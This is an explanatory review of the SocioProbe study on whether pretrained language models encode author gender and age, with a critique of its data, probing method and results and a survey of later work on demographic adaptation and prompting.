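# SocioProbe: what language models learn about the gender and age of authors

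## How SocioProbe tests a model for author gender and age

*SocioProbe* examines whether language models pick up the gender and age of the people whose texts they process. Anne Lauscher of the University of Hamburg, Federico Bianchi of Stanford, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Dirk Hovy of Bocconi University in Milan published it in December 2022 in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a large yearly conference on natural language processing (pages 7901–7918). They concluded that the models do carry this information, more of it for some kinds of text than for others. They also found that a model needs a great deal of training text to acquire the information, and that it is less concentrated in particular parts of the network than information about grammar is.

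Sociolinguists have long known that word choice and sentence structure vary with a speaker's age and gender, and programs that guess an author's profile from a text are older than the models in this study. Lauscher and colleagues used this kind of guessing to test what language models have learned, rather than to improve the guessing itself. If a simple program can predict an author's gender from a model's internal numbers, those numbers must contain some information about gender. They call the information that can be recovered this way sociodemographic knowledge.

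A pretrained language model is a network trained on a large amount of text to predict missing or next words, before any training for a particular task. SocioProbe mostly tests models from two families, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The models date from 2019 to 2021, run on a single graphics processor and are much smaller than the systems of 2026. Each model receives a text with no label identifying its author, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in 6 to 24 steps, called layers. After each layer, every token has a representation, a list of numbers that reflects the token and the words around it. The list has 768 numbers in the mid-sized models and 1,024 in the large ones.

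The study asks five questions.

1. How much do current models encode about an author's gender and age? The test covers eight RoBERTa and DeBERTa models.
2. How much pretraining text does that take? Here the material is the MiniBERTas, twelve RoBERTa-like models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, plus an original RoBERTa trained on about 30 billion.
3. In which layers does the information sit?
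4. Does it sit elsewhere in multilingual models? (The texts are still English.)
5. What does intermediate training do to it, that is, further training of a pretrained model on some other task, such as answering questions or judging sentiment?

Every experiment also includes a more elementary task for comparison, CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

### The texts and their labels

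Part of the data comes from Trustpilot, a website where customers review companies. It includes 5,349 reviews labeled with the author's gender and 5,269 labeled with the author's age group, where "young" means under 35 and "old" means over 45. The age groups come from *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015). Hovy found a clean cut-off hard to justify and chose ranges that gave two groups of similar size with a gap between them. The gap makes the task easier than predicting age in general because it excludes the people closest to the boundary.

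Lauscher and colleagues describe both Trustpilot labels as self-identified, which seems right for age but doubtful for gender. *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender* (Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard, 2015) explains that Trustpilot requires only a name from its users, and that gender and birth year are voluntary. Where gender was missing, Hovy guessed it from the first name if that name occurred with a known gender at least three times and belonged to one gender in 95% of cases. Johannsen and colleagues applied the same thresholds to the same corpus and on average doubled the amount of gender information per language, so roughly half of the gender labels in the corpus as a whole are guesses.

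SocioProbe uses a small sample of that corpus that Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) drew for *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, a study of machine translation. They took American reviews with both the author's age and gender on record, about 2,500 per gender, plus a test set of about 400. They don't say whether they excluded guessed genders. Someone who enters a birth year has probably entered a gender too, so the share of guesses is likely well below half, but neither paper gives a figure. The guesses probably do little damage, because random errors in the labels would tend to lower a probe's score.

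The remaining texts come from RtGender, a corpus that Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues (2018) built to study how people respond to men and women online. It is open to non-commercial research only. SocioProbe uses the original posts, not the responses, from four of its sources, and the route to the gender label differs from one to the next:

- For Facebook, Voigt and colleagues started from Wikipedia categories such as American female tennis players and searched for each person's page. They kept a page only if the name matched exactly, the page category fitted, a gender was on record and Facebook had verified the page. This gave them members of Congress and a mixed group of other public figures (actors, journalists, athletes, novelists).
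- Fitocracy is a fitness site where over 91% of users state their gender and age on their profiles.
- On Reddit the label comes from flairs, short tags that users can show beside their names. Voigt and colleagues found people whose flair gave a gender, for example "male" on a forum called AskMen, and then collected their posts from other forums.

The table combines the text counts in SocioProbe with the author counts that Voigt and colleagues give.

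| Source | Label | Texts available | Larger group | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | gender | 5,349 | women, 50% | not given |
| Trustpilot | age | 5,269 | under 35, 52% | not given |
| Facebook, Congress | gender | 510,135 | men, 75% | 306 men, 96 women |
| Facebook, public figures | gender | 133,017 | women, 67% | 41 men, 64 women |
| Fitocracy | gender | 318,535 | men, 55% | 52,432 men, 47,498 women |
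| Reddit | gender | 1,453,512 | men, 79% | 19,010 men, 11,116 women |

The two papers give different numbers of Facebook posts (Voigt and colleagues count 399,037 and 117,811), but this hardly matters because Lauscher and colleagues cut each RtGender source to 20,000 texts.

The last column matters more. The 20,000 posts by 105 public figures average about 190 per person. Lauscher and colleagues describe an ordinary split into training and test texts and do not mention keeping all of a person's posts in the same set. If they did not, nearly everyone in the test set also appears in the training set. A probe could then score well by recognising a particular news anchor, whose gender it has already seen, without learning anything that holds for women or men in general. Recognising individuals would help much less on the Reddit data, which has some 30,000 authors.

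SocioProbe treats gender as binary throughout. Lauscher and colleagues say they knew of no suitable data without this limit. They expect their results to hold under a fuller treatment of gender, but they did not test this.

### From text to score

Lauscher and colleagues run each text through the model without changing its weights. They then average the token representations from one layer, leaving out the special tokens that the model adds. This turns a review of any length into a single list of numbers. They use the last layer for the questions about overall knowledge and pretraining data, and repeat the test at every layer for the other three.

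The averaged list goes into the probe, a small classifier with two layers. The probe multiplies the numbers by learned weights, sets negative results to zero and produces two probabilities that add up to one, such as 0.7 for "woman" and 0.3 for "man". Training adjusts only the probe. The paper doesn't give the width of the probe's hidden layer, so anyone repeating the test will have to look for it in the published code.

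For each RtGender source, SocioProbe trains the probe on 80% of the texts (16,000), validates it on 10% and scores it on the other 10%. Training uses batches of 32 and the Adam optimiser, a standard method for adjusting weights, with a learning rate of 0.001. The rate is halved whenever a pass through the data doesn't improve results on the validation texts, and training stops after five passes without improvement.

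SocioProbe uses an existing split of the Trustpilot data, which Lauscher and colleagues credit to the 2020 translation study in one place and to Hovy's 2015 paper in another. The sample size suggests that the split comes from the 2020 study, since Hovy's sets were far larger. Hovy divided his data 60:40 and set nothing aside for validation. The 2020 study doesn't describe a separate validation set either, so the texts used to decide when to stop training must have come from a source that SocioProbe doesn't specify.

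Each experiment runs five times with different random starting weights for the probe, and the paper reports the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation therefore reflects variation from the starting weights, but not from which texts ended up in the test set. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from the choice of test texts is about one percentage point with 2,000 texts and about two and a half with 400, as in the Trustpilot test set of 2020.

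The score is F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a given label it combines precision (how many of the texts that the probe marked "woman" are by women) with recall (how many of the texts by women it marked so):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each label has its own F1 score, and Lauscher and colleagues do not state how they combined the two. The choice makes little difference on balanced data. It could make a large difference on the Reddit data, because they also do not state whether the 20,000 texts keep the corpus's 79% share of men. If they do, a program that always answers "man" gets an F1 of 88 for "man" and 0 for "woman", or 44 as a plain average.

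### Measuring effort as well as success

A high score alone does not show whether the probe succeeded because the representations encode the property plainly or because the probe is powerful enough to infer it from whatever input it receives.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, show that a probe's accuracy can be higher on a nonsense task than on a real one. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an earlier pretrained model. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict random tags, with each distinct word keeping the same tag wherever it occurs. These tags have no linguistic content, so the probe can only memorise them. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probes reached 93.7% accuracy on parts of speech and 96.3% on the random tags.

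To fix this, they measure the minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. A coin-flip guess takes one bit, a confident correct prediction takes much less, and a confident wrong one takes several. In the ELMo example, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the nonsense 302,000, so MDL correctly ranks the real tags ahead of the nonsense. One layer up, accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the nonsense, while the code for the nonsense was more than five times as long.

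The receiver does not have a trained probe at the outset, of course. The variant that SocioProbe uses, the online code, deals with this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block goes out at the full price. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything up to that point, and carry on to the end. In a notation slightly simpler than that of Voita and Titov, the total is

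$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \bigl(-\log_2 q_b(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr)$$

Here *m* is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels (two for gender) and *B* is the number of blocks. For text *j*, *x* is the representation and *y* is the correct label. *q* is the probability the probe gives to that label after training on all the earlier blocks. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of the data, roughly doubling until the last block runs from 50% to 100%.

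An example with invented losses and only three blocks shows the arithmetic. Without any learning, 16,000 two-class labels cost 16,000 bits.

| Block | Labels | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no probe yet | 512 | 1.0 | 512 |
| Second, probe trained on 512 labels | 3,488 | 0.9 | 3,139 |
| Third, probe trained on 4,000 labels | 12,000 | 0.8 | 9,600 |
| Total | 16,000 | | 13,251 |

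The probe compresses the labels by a factor of 16,000 / 13,251, or 1.21. Suppose a second model's probe learns nothing from the first 512 labels but does just as well as the other probe on the last block. Its total code length is 13,600 bits, which gives a compression of 1.18. Its code is longer because it needed more examples to become equally good.

Raw code lengths grow with the number of texts, so they are comparable between two models on the same source but not between Trustpilot and Reddit. Unbalanced labels also shorten the code because, as Voita and Titov point out, a sender can ignore the representations and use only the share of each label. If the Reddit sample is 79% men, this alone compresses 16,000 labels to about 11,900 bits, which is better compression than in the example above.

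SocioProbe's printed formula for MDL needs correcting before use. Lauscher and colleagues define MDL as the code length of the first block minus the sum of the later "losses". Subtraction is right only if those terms are log-likelihoods, which are negative. Losses are usually positive, and subtracting them would make the example's total about −12,227 bits. Their prose correctly describes a sum, so this looks like a slip of notation. They also describe training the probe on each portion and testing it on the next, but in the method they cite, the probe trains on all portions so far. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) gives both the formula and the procedure correctly.

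### The missing baselines

SocioProbe closely follows the design of Zhang and colleagues, and Bowman is an author of both papers. But Lauscher and colleagues don't report one of the earlier study's safeguards, a comparison with untrained models. Zhang and colleagues also probed three RoBERTa models with random weights, which had not been trained on any text. They argue that when the representations are random, the score reflects the probe's own ability, and only the improvement over that score is due to the model.

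SocioProbe doesn't test an untrained network, which would have been informative for gender and age. Even an untrained network tends to give a word similar numbers each time it occurs, so a probe might learn, without any pretraining, that reviews mentioning "my husband" are mostly by women. Individual words can reveal a lot about gender. On the posts of the Facebook public figures, Voigt and colleagues identified the author's gender with 80.3% accuracy using a simple statistical model of single words. The closest models to an untrained one in SocioProbe are the smallest MiniBERTas, trained on one million words. They have 6 layers, while the larger MiniBERTas have 12, so the amount of training text and the size of the network change together.

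The paper also reports no control task as John Hewitt and Percy Liang defined the term in 2019, which is a task with random labels like the nonsense tags above. Lauscher and colleagues call CoLA their "control task", but its labels are real. CoLA therefore shows how gender and age compare with grammar, but not how much a probe achieves by memorising.

These gaps affect comparisons between models less than the claim that the models encode gender and age at all, because every model is tested on the same texts with the same type of probe. Lauscher and colleagues take the agreement between F1 and MDL as a sign that their approach is valid, but both measures are computed from the same posts by the same people. A probe that recognised individual politicians would both raise the F1 and shorten the code. One could test for this by giving each author a random label, the same for all of that author's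 posts, and measuring how well the probe predicts it.

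## What the probes found, and how far each result can be trusted

SocioProbe's highest gender score, an average F1 of 80.68 with RoBERTa large, comes from the source with the fewest authors, the Facebook posts of 105 public figures. Only CoLA was easier for the probe than these posts. For posts by members of Congress, Lauscher and colleagues report 57.32, apparently with the same model. The paper plots its other scores without printing the numbers, so only 80.68 and 57.32 can be compared exactly with other work.

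### How much the models encode

The score of 57.32 is weak, since random guessing would score about 50. The 80.68 is harder to judge because SocioProbe does not state how it combines the F1 scores for the two labels. If the sample keeps the corpus's 67% share of posts by women, always answering "woman" would score 80.0 on that label, so an F1 of 80.68 for "woman" alone would mean the probe had learned almost nothing. The figure is more likely an average over both labels, because simple word counts already separate the men from the women in this group.

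The word counts come from Voigt and colleagues, who in 2018 trained their classifier on nine tenths of the texts and tested it on the rest, using each tenth as the test set in turn.

| Source | Authors | Word counts (accuracy, %) | RoBERTa large (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, public figures | 105 | 80.3 | 80.68 |
| Facebook, Congress | 402 | 63.9 | 57.32 |
| TED talks | 1,420 | 80.5 | not tested |
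| Reddit | 30,126 | 53.5 | in a graph only |
| Fitocracy | 99,930 | 57.7 | in a graph only |

Always answering "man" would be right for 75% of the Congress posts and 79% of the Reddit posts. The accuracies of 63.9% and 53.5% therefore make sense only if Voigt and colleagues first balanced the genders, which would put chance at 50%.

The last two columns use different metrics and samples. Voigt and colleagues had up to 399,037 Congress posts to train on, while the probe had 16,000, which may be why word counts look better there. Still, the table gives no evidence that RoBERTa large's representations reveal more about an author's gender than word counts do.

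Lauscher and colleagues attribute the gap between the two Facebook groups to formality: gender shows less in formal settings. They cite Voigt and colleagues in support, but the lowest accuracies in that 2018 paper come from Reddit and Fitocracy, which are informal. Topic may explain more of the gap, because members of Congress tend to write about the same things, while the public figures come from very different fields. Voigt and colleagues consider the shared subject matter in the Congress data a strong control for content. Among the public figures, if most of the tennis players in the sample are women, a probe can score well by detecting talk of tennis.

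The probe could also be recognising individual authors, a risk that the 2018 paper does not mention guarding against either. The table partly fits this explanation, since accuracy is very high for the source with 105 authors and lowest for the two sources with tens of thousands. The TED talks fit it less well, although lines from a single talk may have ended up on both sides of the split. SocioProbe's published code should show how the split worked. Unless the split separates authors, 80.68 measures accuracy on these 105 people and is weak evidence of how well the probe would do on a stranger's posts.

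Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024), in *Gender Identity in Pretrained Language Models*, repeated the procedure on transcripts of YouTube videos by 168 people whose gender identity they took from Wikidata. RoBERTa large again scored 81, this time at telling cisgender men from cisgender women (cisgender people identify with the gender assigned to them at birth). The new data may have the same weakness as the old, because they split short segments of the transcripts 80:10:10 and do not mention keeping each speaker's segments in one part.

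SocioProbe tested whether characteristic words were behind the result by masking the words each speaker used unusually often, such as a habitual sign-off. This removed about 14% of all tokens. On a harder task with five groups (cisgender women and men, transgender women and men, and non-binary people), masking lowered F1 by about 5 points, and every model stayed well above the chance level of 20. Characteristic words therefore explain only part of the score. But masking doesn't remove a speaker's sentence rhythm or favourite subjects, and a probe could use those too. The differences between groups don't show whether the probe recognised individual speakers. The six transgender men were comparatively easy to identify, as one would expect if it did, but so were the 79 cisgender men, while the 15 non-binary speakers were among the hardest.

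Knupleš and colleagues also read SocioProbe's MDL values for the public figures off its graph and got roughly 260 to 300. These values are too small to be total bits, because every wrong prediction adds at least one bit. A probe that mislabels a fifth of 16,000 texts would need more than 3,000 bits for its errors alone. The plotted values may be sums of the average loss in each batch of 32 texts, which would be about this size. Readers can still use them to rank models on the same source, but anyone who applies the MDL formula should expect much larger values.

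The comparison between model families is less affected by these problems. DeBERTa v3 is stronger than RoBERTa on general language tests. Lauscher and colleagues cite figures from DeBERTa's developers that give the large version a 6.93-point lead on CoLA. Yet RoBERTa large encoded gender and age about as well as DeBERTa large, or better. On the YouTube transcripts, RoBERTa large and the original DeBERTa large both scored 81, and DeBERTa v3 large scored 78.

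These comparisons use only the last layer, which may be a poor layer to test in DeBERTa v3. In the layer-by-layer tests, the base version often did better at lower layers. The large version showed no advantage in those tests either, so the finding probably holds for it.

### How much text it takes

The MiniBERTas, which were pretrained on four different amounts of text, give some idea of how much pretraining contributes to these scores. The text was sampled from Wikipedia and Smashwords, a site for self-published books. For each amount, the developers trained 25 versions (10 for the largest) with different settings and released the three that best predicted missing words. The 30-billion-word model in the comparison is the original RoBERTa base.

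Lauscher and colleagues also estimate what such models cost to train, using a method from *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner, 2021). The method starts with the cost of one training run of RoBERTa base, which used 1,024 graphics processors for 24 hours at $2.48 an hour each, or $60,948 in total. It scales this cost by the number of words and multiplies it by the number of runs. The last column of the table gives the gains that Pérez-Mayos and colleagues measured when they trained the same MiniBERTas for dependency parsing, the task of working out the grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

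| Words of pretraining text | Cost ($) | CO₂ (lbs) | Average F1 gain over the next smaller amount | Gain in parsing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 5.825 | – | – |
| 10 million | 500 | 58.25 | 2.61 | 14.48 |
| 100 million | 5,075 | 582.5 | 1.98 | 4.04 |
| 1 billion | 20,320 | 2,330 | 0.30 | 1.76 |
| 30 billion | 609,600 | 69,900 | 8.56 | not tested |

The $609,600 figure is ten times the cost of one run. Lauscher and colleagues do not explain the factor of ten, which matches the number of runs for the 1-billion-word models. They think the estimates are generally too high because hardware has become cheaper. For the small models, the estimates may instead be too low, because a model can train on the same small text many times and the method counts the cost of each word only once.

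Lauscher and colleagues conclude from the gains that models need large amounts of text to learn about gender and age, and that the learning curves do not flatten. But the curves do flatten up to a billion words, where the average gain falls to 0.30, as they acknowledge in their discussion of costs. Only the final step supports their claim of continuing growth. That step increases the text thirtyfold rather than tenfold, but this explains little of the 8.56-point jump, which still works out to about 5.8 points per tenfold increase.

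The final step also changes the kind of text. Zhang and colleagues note that RoBERTa base was trained on news and web pages as well as Wikipedia and books. Web pages probably contain more informal first-person writing, like that in reviews and posts, than an encyclopedia does, so the new sources could account for much of the gain. Testing this would require a model trained on 1 billion words of the wider mixture or 30 billion words of the narrower one, and the study has neither.

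The first step has a similar problem, since the smallest models also have fewer layers. Only the steps from 10 million to 1 billion words change the amount of text while keeping the sources and the network's size the same. Together, these steps increase the text a hundredfold and add 2.28 points.

Even that number is uncertain, because models trained on the same amount of text can differ a good deal. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found a gap of about 6.5 points between two of the 1-billion-word models on a test of how well their representations reflect sentence structure. Averaging over three models reduces this problem for the MiniBERTas, but there is only one RoBERTa base. The averages in the cost table cover "all data sets", which may include CoLA. CoLA's curve is much steeper, so if it is included, the gains for gender and age alone could be smaller.

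The contrast with syntax is better supported. Zhang and colleagues probed the same models and estimated that about 10 million words of training text are enough for 90% of the improvement on syntax. They saw little further change beyond 100 million words, even in RoBERTa base. Scores on a commonsense reasoning test rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. So whatever distinguishes RoBERTa base from the MiniBERTas did little for syntax but apparently helped a lot with gender and age.

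Lauscher and colleagues say that their gains as training data grows to 1 billion words are smaller than those Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found on syntactic tasks. This is clearly true of parsing. For part-of-speech labeling, the gains were 2.73, 1.11 and 0.50 points, similar to those for gender and age, but the smallest models already scored 91.69 and had little room to improve. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also retrained the whole model for each task, so the point gains are only roughly comparable.

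SocioProbe says in its introduction that models acquire knowledge of authors' gender and age "in the later stages". The experiments don't test that, because they compare finished models and don't track any model through training.

### Which layers hold the information

Lauscher and colleagues probed every layer of the base and large versions of RoBERTa, the original DeBERTa and DeBERTa v3. Higher layers tended to give better scores, for example for age on Trustpilot and gender on Reddit, but the differences were small compared with the variation across the five runs of each probe. On CoLA the improvement from lower to higher layers was much clearer. DeBERTa v3 base often scored better in its lower layers, for instance on the Congress posts.

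Early in the paper, Lauscher and colleagues place this knowledge "in the higher layers of most PLMs" (pretrained language models), but in the conclusion they call it "much more diffuse" than simpler linguistic information. Both can be true if scores rise slightly toward the top layers, but the first statement alone suggests a sharper pattern than the experiments found.

The finding that the information is "diffuse" across layers also needs some caution. When a probe scores 57 and guessing scores 50, there is little room for any layer to stand out, so a weak signal will look evenly spread wherever it comes from. Lauscher and colleagues suggest that the spread reflects the different ways in which people express age and gender, some through vocabulary and some through sentence structure. The probe may also rely mostly on telltale words. Information about which words a text contains is there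 from the start, and later layers preserve much of it, so scores would again be similar throughout. The tests begin after the first layer and leave out the word vectors that the model starts from, before it takes any context into account. Probing those vectors would have shown how well a probe can score from the words alone.

The multilingual models showed the same pattern as the English ones, with slightly lower scores. In both sizes of XLM-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa trained on many languages, the probes did better on the higher layers, while in the multilingual DeBERTa v3 base they did better on the lower ones. Lauscher and colleagues take the recurring DeBERTa pattern as a hint that the pretraining method affects which layers hold the information, though no experiment varied the method alone. The idea is plausible because DeBERTa v3 learns to spot words that another network has swapped into a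 text, while RoBERTa learns to fill in blanks.

SocioProbe tested multilingual models partly because languages express gender and age differently, but it used only English texts, so its results show little about those differences. In French, for example, a woman writes "je suis contente" and a man "je suis content" for "I am happy", so a probe might find gender in quite different layers than in English.

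### What further training does

Lauscher and colleagues expected intermediate training to help. They thought that training on sentiment might make information about an author's age and gender more prominent, because it can be useful for judging sentiment. They compared the original RoBERTa large with six versions that other people had already trained further, each on a different task: labeling parts of speech, finding names, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, judging sentiment, and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA).

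Training on CoLA improved the CoLA scores from layer 5 of 24 upward. The gender and age scores showed no comparable gain. For example, training on question answering did not help with gender on Trustpilot, and training on sentiment or sentence inference lowered the gender scores for the public figures. The losses were much smaller than the gains on CoLA and mostly in the last 5 to 10 layers, although for age on Trustpilot they began as early as layer 10.

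Lauscher and colleagues say that the further training "overwrites" the knowledge in the last layers. A lower score shows only that this type of probe recovers less from the average of the token representations. The information may still be there in a form that a small probe cannot learn to read from 16,000 examples, or it may survive in individual tokens and get lost in the averaging. Classifiers for sentiment and sentence inference commonly read a special token at the start of the text, which SocioProbe leaves out of the average, so some of the information could have moved there.

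Some evidence suggests that probes on fixed representations understate what a model can do. When Knupleš and colleagues trained entire models on the five gender groups, F1 was up to 10 points higher than with the probes. Part of that gain surely came from new learning from the labels, so it doesn't prove that the models already had the information. A more direct test would count how many labeled texts a further-trained model needs to regain its original score, and if it needs only a handful, the further training did not overwrite the information.

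The choice of models is a further weakness, because the six versions come from several publishers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and each task has only one. Their developers may have used different learning rates and training times, and the training sets differ in size. A loss after sentiment training could therefore come from the task itself or from one developer's settings. The five runs cannot separate these causes because they vary only the probe. Ranking the tasks by how much they weaken the signal would require several models per task, trained with matched settings.

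## Adapting a model to its authors' gender or age

Word use varies with age and gender, so a program that treats all authors alike may misinterpret what some of them write. Demographic adaptation addresses this by taking the author's age or gender into account. For example, if younger reviewers call a good product "sick" while older ones use the word only for illness, a sentiment classifier that uses the reviewer's age can classify more of these reviews correctly. Hovy, who called for demographic adaptation in 2015, also saw a risk of unfairness, because businesses increasingly rely on such programs for decisions and a program that handles one group's language badly puts that group at a disadvantage.

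SocioProbe's results are only partly encouraging for adapting a model to its authors' gender or age. The models contain some information about these traits, but it is weak and diffuse. Training on tasks such as sentiment analysis did not strengthen it, so someone has to supply the demographic information, either during training or when the model is in use.

### Separate classifiers for each group

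Hovy's study predates large pretrained models. It used word embeddings, which represented each word as a fixed list of 100 numbers regardless of context. Hovy trained one set of embeddings on women's Trustpilot reviews, one on men's and one on an equal mix of both. All three used the same amount of text, so differences in the amount of training data could not explain any difference in performance.

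Hovy compared a mixed classifier, trained on reviews by both men and women, with a pair of classifiers, one per gender. With the pair, each test review went to the classifier for its author's gender, so this method works only where that gender is known. The tasks were to classify a review as negative, neutral or positive, assign it to one of five topics, and predict its author's age group. Hovy balanced the ratings and topics because women gave more positive ratings than men and most often reviewed pet suppliers, while men most often reviewed computer shops. Otherwise, a classifier could have gained from these differences even if men and women wrote alike.

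Hovy then repeated the experiment with separate classifiers for the two age groups. The table gives average F1 over five countries.

| Separate classifiers for | Task | Mixed | Separate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 0.24 |
| Women and men | Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 0.48 |
| Women and men | Author's age group | 59.15 | 59.53 | 0.38 |
| Under 35 and over 45 | Sentiment | 55.89 | 56.44 | 0.55 |
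| Under 35 and over 45 | Topic | 53.22 | 53.26 | 0.04 |
| Under 35 and over 45 | Author's gender | 57.05 | 57.59 | 0.54 |

Every average rises, but by about half a point at most. The separate classifiers scored higher in 23 of the 30 individual comparisons, and eight of those gains were statistically significant. One loss was also significant. The age-specific classifiers scored 1.50 points lower on the topics of German reviews, the largest difference in either direction. Hovy called the improvements small but consistent, which is fair for the averages, but they are modest for a method that requires knowing every author's group.

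### Training a pretrained model on group labels

In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher, Hovy and colleagues (2022) tested whether these gains hold in pretrained models. They gave multilingual BERT, which was pretrained on 104 languages, intermediate training on Trustpilot reviews from the same five countries. They used 100,000 reviews per gender, or 50,000 per age group.

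During this training, the model learns to fill in the 15% of tokens that the researchers masked and to predict the author's group. One version predicts the group from a special token at the start of the review, and the other predicts it from the masked tokens. Hung and colleagues expected the first version to pick up more complex patterns, such as sentence structure, and the second to pick up mostly vocabulary.

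Each job has its own loss, a measure of error, and the two losses are on different scales. The training therefore minimises a weighted total:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\eta_w} L_{\text{words}} + \eta_w\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{-\eta_g} L_{\text{group}} + \eta_g\right)$$

The network learns the two values of η along with its other weights. A larger η reduces the weight on its loss, and adding η to the total stops the network from shrinking both weights to nothing. For a given loss *L*, the total is smallest when η = ln *L*, which gives that loss a weight of 1/(2*L*). With invented losses of 2.0 for the words and 0.65 for the group, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.77. Each task would then contribute 0.5, so neither would dominate just because its loss is larger.

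Hung and colleagues then trained the adapted models on sentiment or topic and tested them on new reviews. Unlike Hovy's paired classifiers, these models are not given the author's gender with the review and have to infer it from the text. The most useful comparison is with plain training, which is masked-word training on the same reviews without group labels. The table gives average F1 on test sets that mix both groups, and its adapted models are the version that predicts the group from masked tokens.

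| Starting model | Groups | Task | No further training | Plain training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | gender | Sentiment | 67.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | gender | Topic | 61.4 | 62.2 | 62.1 |
| Multilingual | age | Sentiment | 60.2 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Multilingual | age | Topic | 58.0 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Single-language | gender | Sentiment | 68.5 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
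| Single-language | gender | Topic | 62.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Single-language | age | Sentiment | 61.2 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Single-language | age | Topic | 59.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |

Adapting multilingual BERT with gender labels raises its score on sentiment analysis from 67.0 to 68.6. Training without the labels already gives 68.0, so most of the gain comes from exposure to the language of reviews. The labels add 0.1 points on the test set with only women's reviews and nothing on the one with only men's.

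The single-language rows come from a second control. Multilingual BERT divides its capacity among many languages, so extra text in four of them may improve its command of those four. Hung and colleagues repeated the experiment with single-language BERT models and concluded that the gains from adaptation vanish. Their figures support only a narrower conclusion. On sentiment, the benefit of plain training shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but the labels still add about half a point, as before. Most of that half point comes from France, where the labels add 1.9 points, compared with an average of 0.15 in the other four countries. Hung and colleagues report that the overall advantage is not statistically significant.

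Age labels did worse. In the single-language models, they lowered sentiment scores by about a point compared with plain training. They also did not help multilingual BERT predict an author's age group, which was their purpose. On the reviews from the sentiment task, the model scored 60.0 on age prediction with the labels and 62.5 with plain training.

If the labels taught a model how women and men write in general, that knowledge should carry over to other kinds of text. Hung and colleagues tested this by switching the intermediate training to social media posts for gender and blogs for age, while still testing on British and American reviews. Training became less useful both with and without the labels. The gender-trained model lost 1.0 point on sentiment and 0.6 on topics, while the plainly trained one lost 0.8 and 0.2. These differences are small and come from only two countries, so they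 prove little, but they give no sign that knowledge about gender carried over.

Hung and colleagues' summary of their evidence is not entirely consistent. They fitted a regression that predicts each model's gain from the country, the training method and other features. They conclude from this regression and their scores that gender adaptation generally helps and age adaptation does not, yet their final conclusion calls the effect of demographics negligible. Much of the inconsistency arises because the regression measures gains over a model with no further training. For sentiment with gender, it attributes a gain of 1.0 point to training with labels and 0.8 to training without them, so the labels account for only 0.2 points of the gain.

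### Stating demographics in a prompt

A large language model can be adapted more easily by describing the person in the prompt. Most research on this method concerns the person judging a text rather than its author, for example by asking whether a 40-year-old woman would find a comment offensive. SocioProbe measured a different kind of knowledge, but both kinds of research face the problem of separating the effect of demographics from the effects of everything that comes with them.

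An early large test was *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* by Beck, Schuff, Lauscher and colleagues (2023). They ran 17 models on seven datasets, with and without a profile giving gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. In extreme cases, adding the profile changed more than 80% of a model's answers. When InstructGPT had to predict individual raters' answers on five-point scales, real profiles raised its accuracy from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment.

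Gains in predicting the raters' combined verdict reached 8 points, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the profiles. The answer with profiles was a majority vote over several predictions, while the answer without them was a single prediction, and voting can improve accuracy by itself. For five of the datasets, the profiles belonged to raters of a different dataset, yet one model still gained 6 points on one of these. Rewording the instruction while keeping the profile the same changed up to 35% of answers.

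Later studies also found both gains and losses. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that naming a rater's ethnicity helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black participants would find a comment. It made no difference to GPT-4 on that task and made both models worse at predicting Black participants' politeness ratings.

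In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) prompted five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with every combination of the available rater attributes. They measured agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On toxicity, four of the five models improved with the right attributes. Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252. One to three attributes usually worked best, and the full set was never the best on toxicity. However, eight attributes allow 255 combinations, so the best one will score well partly by luck, and a test on new data would show whether its advantage holds.

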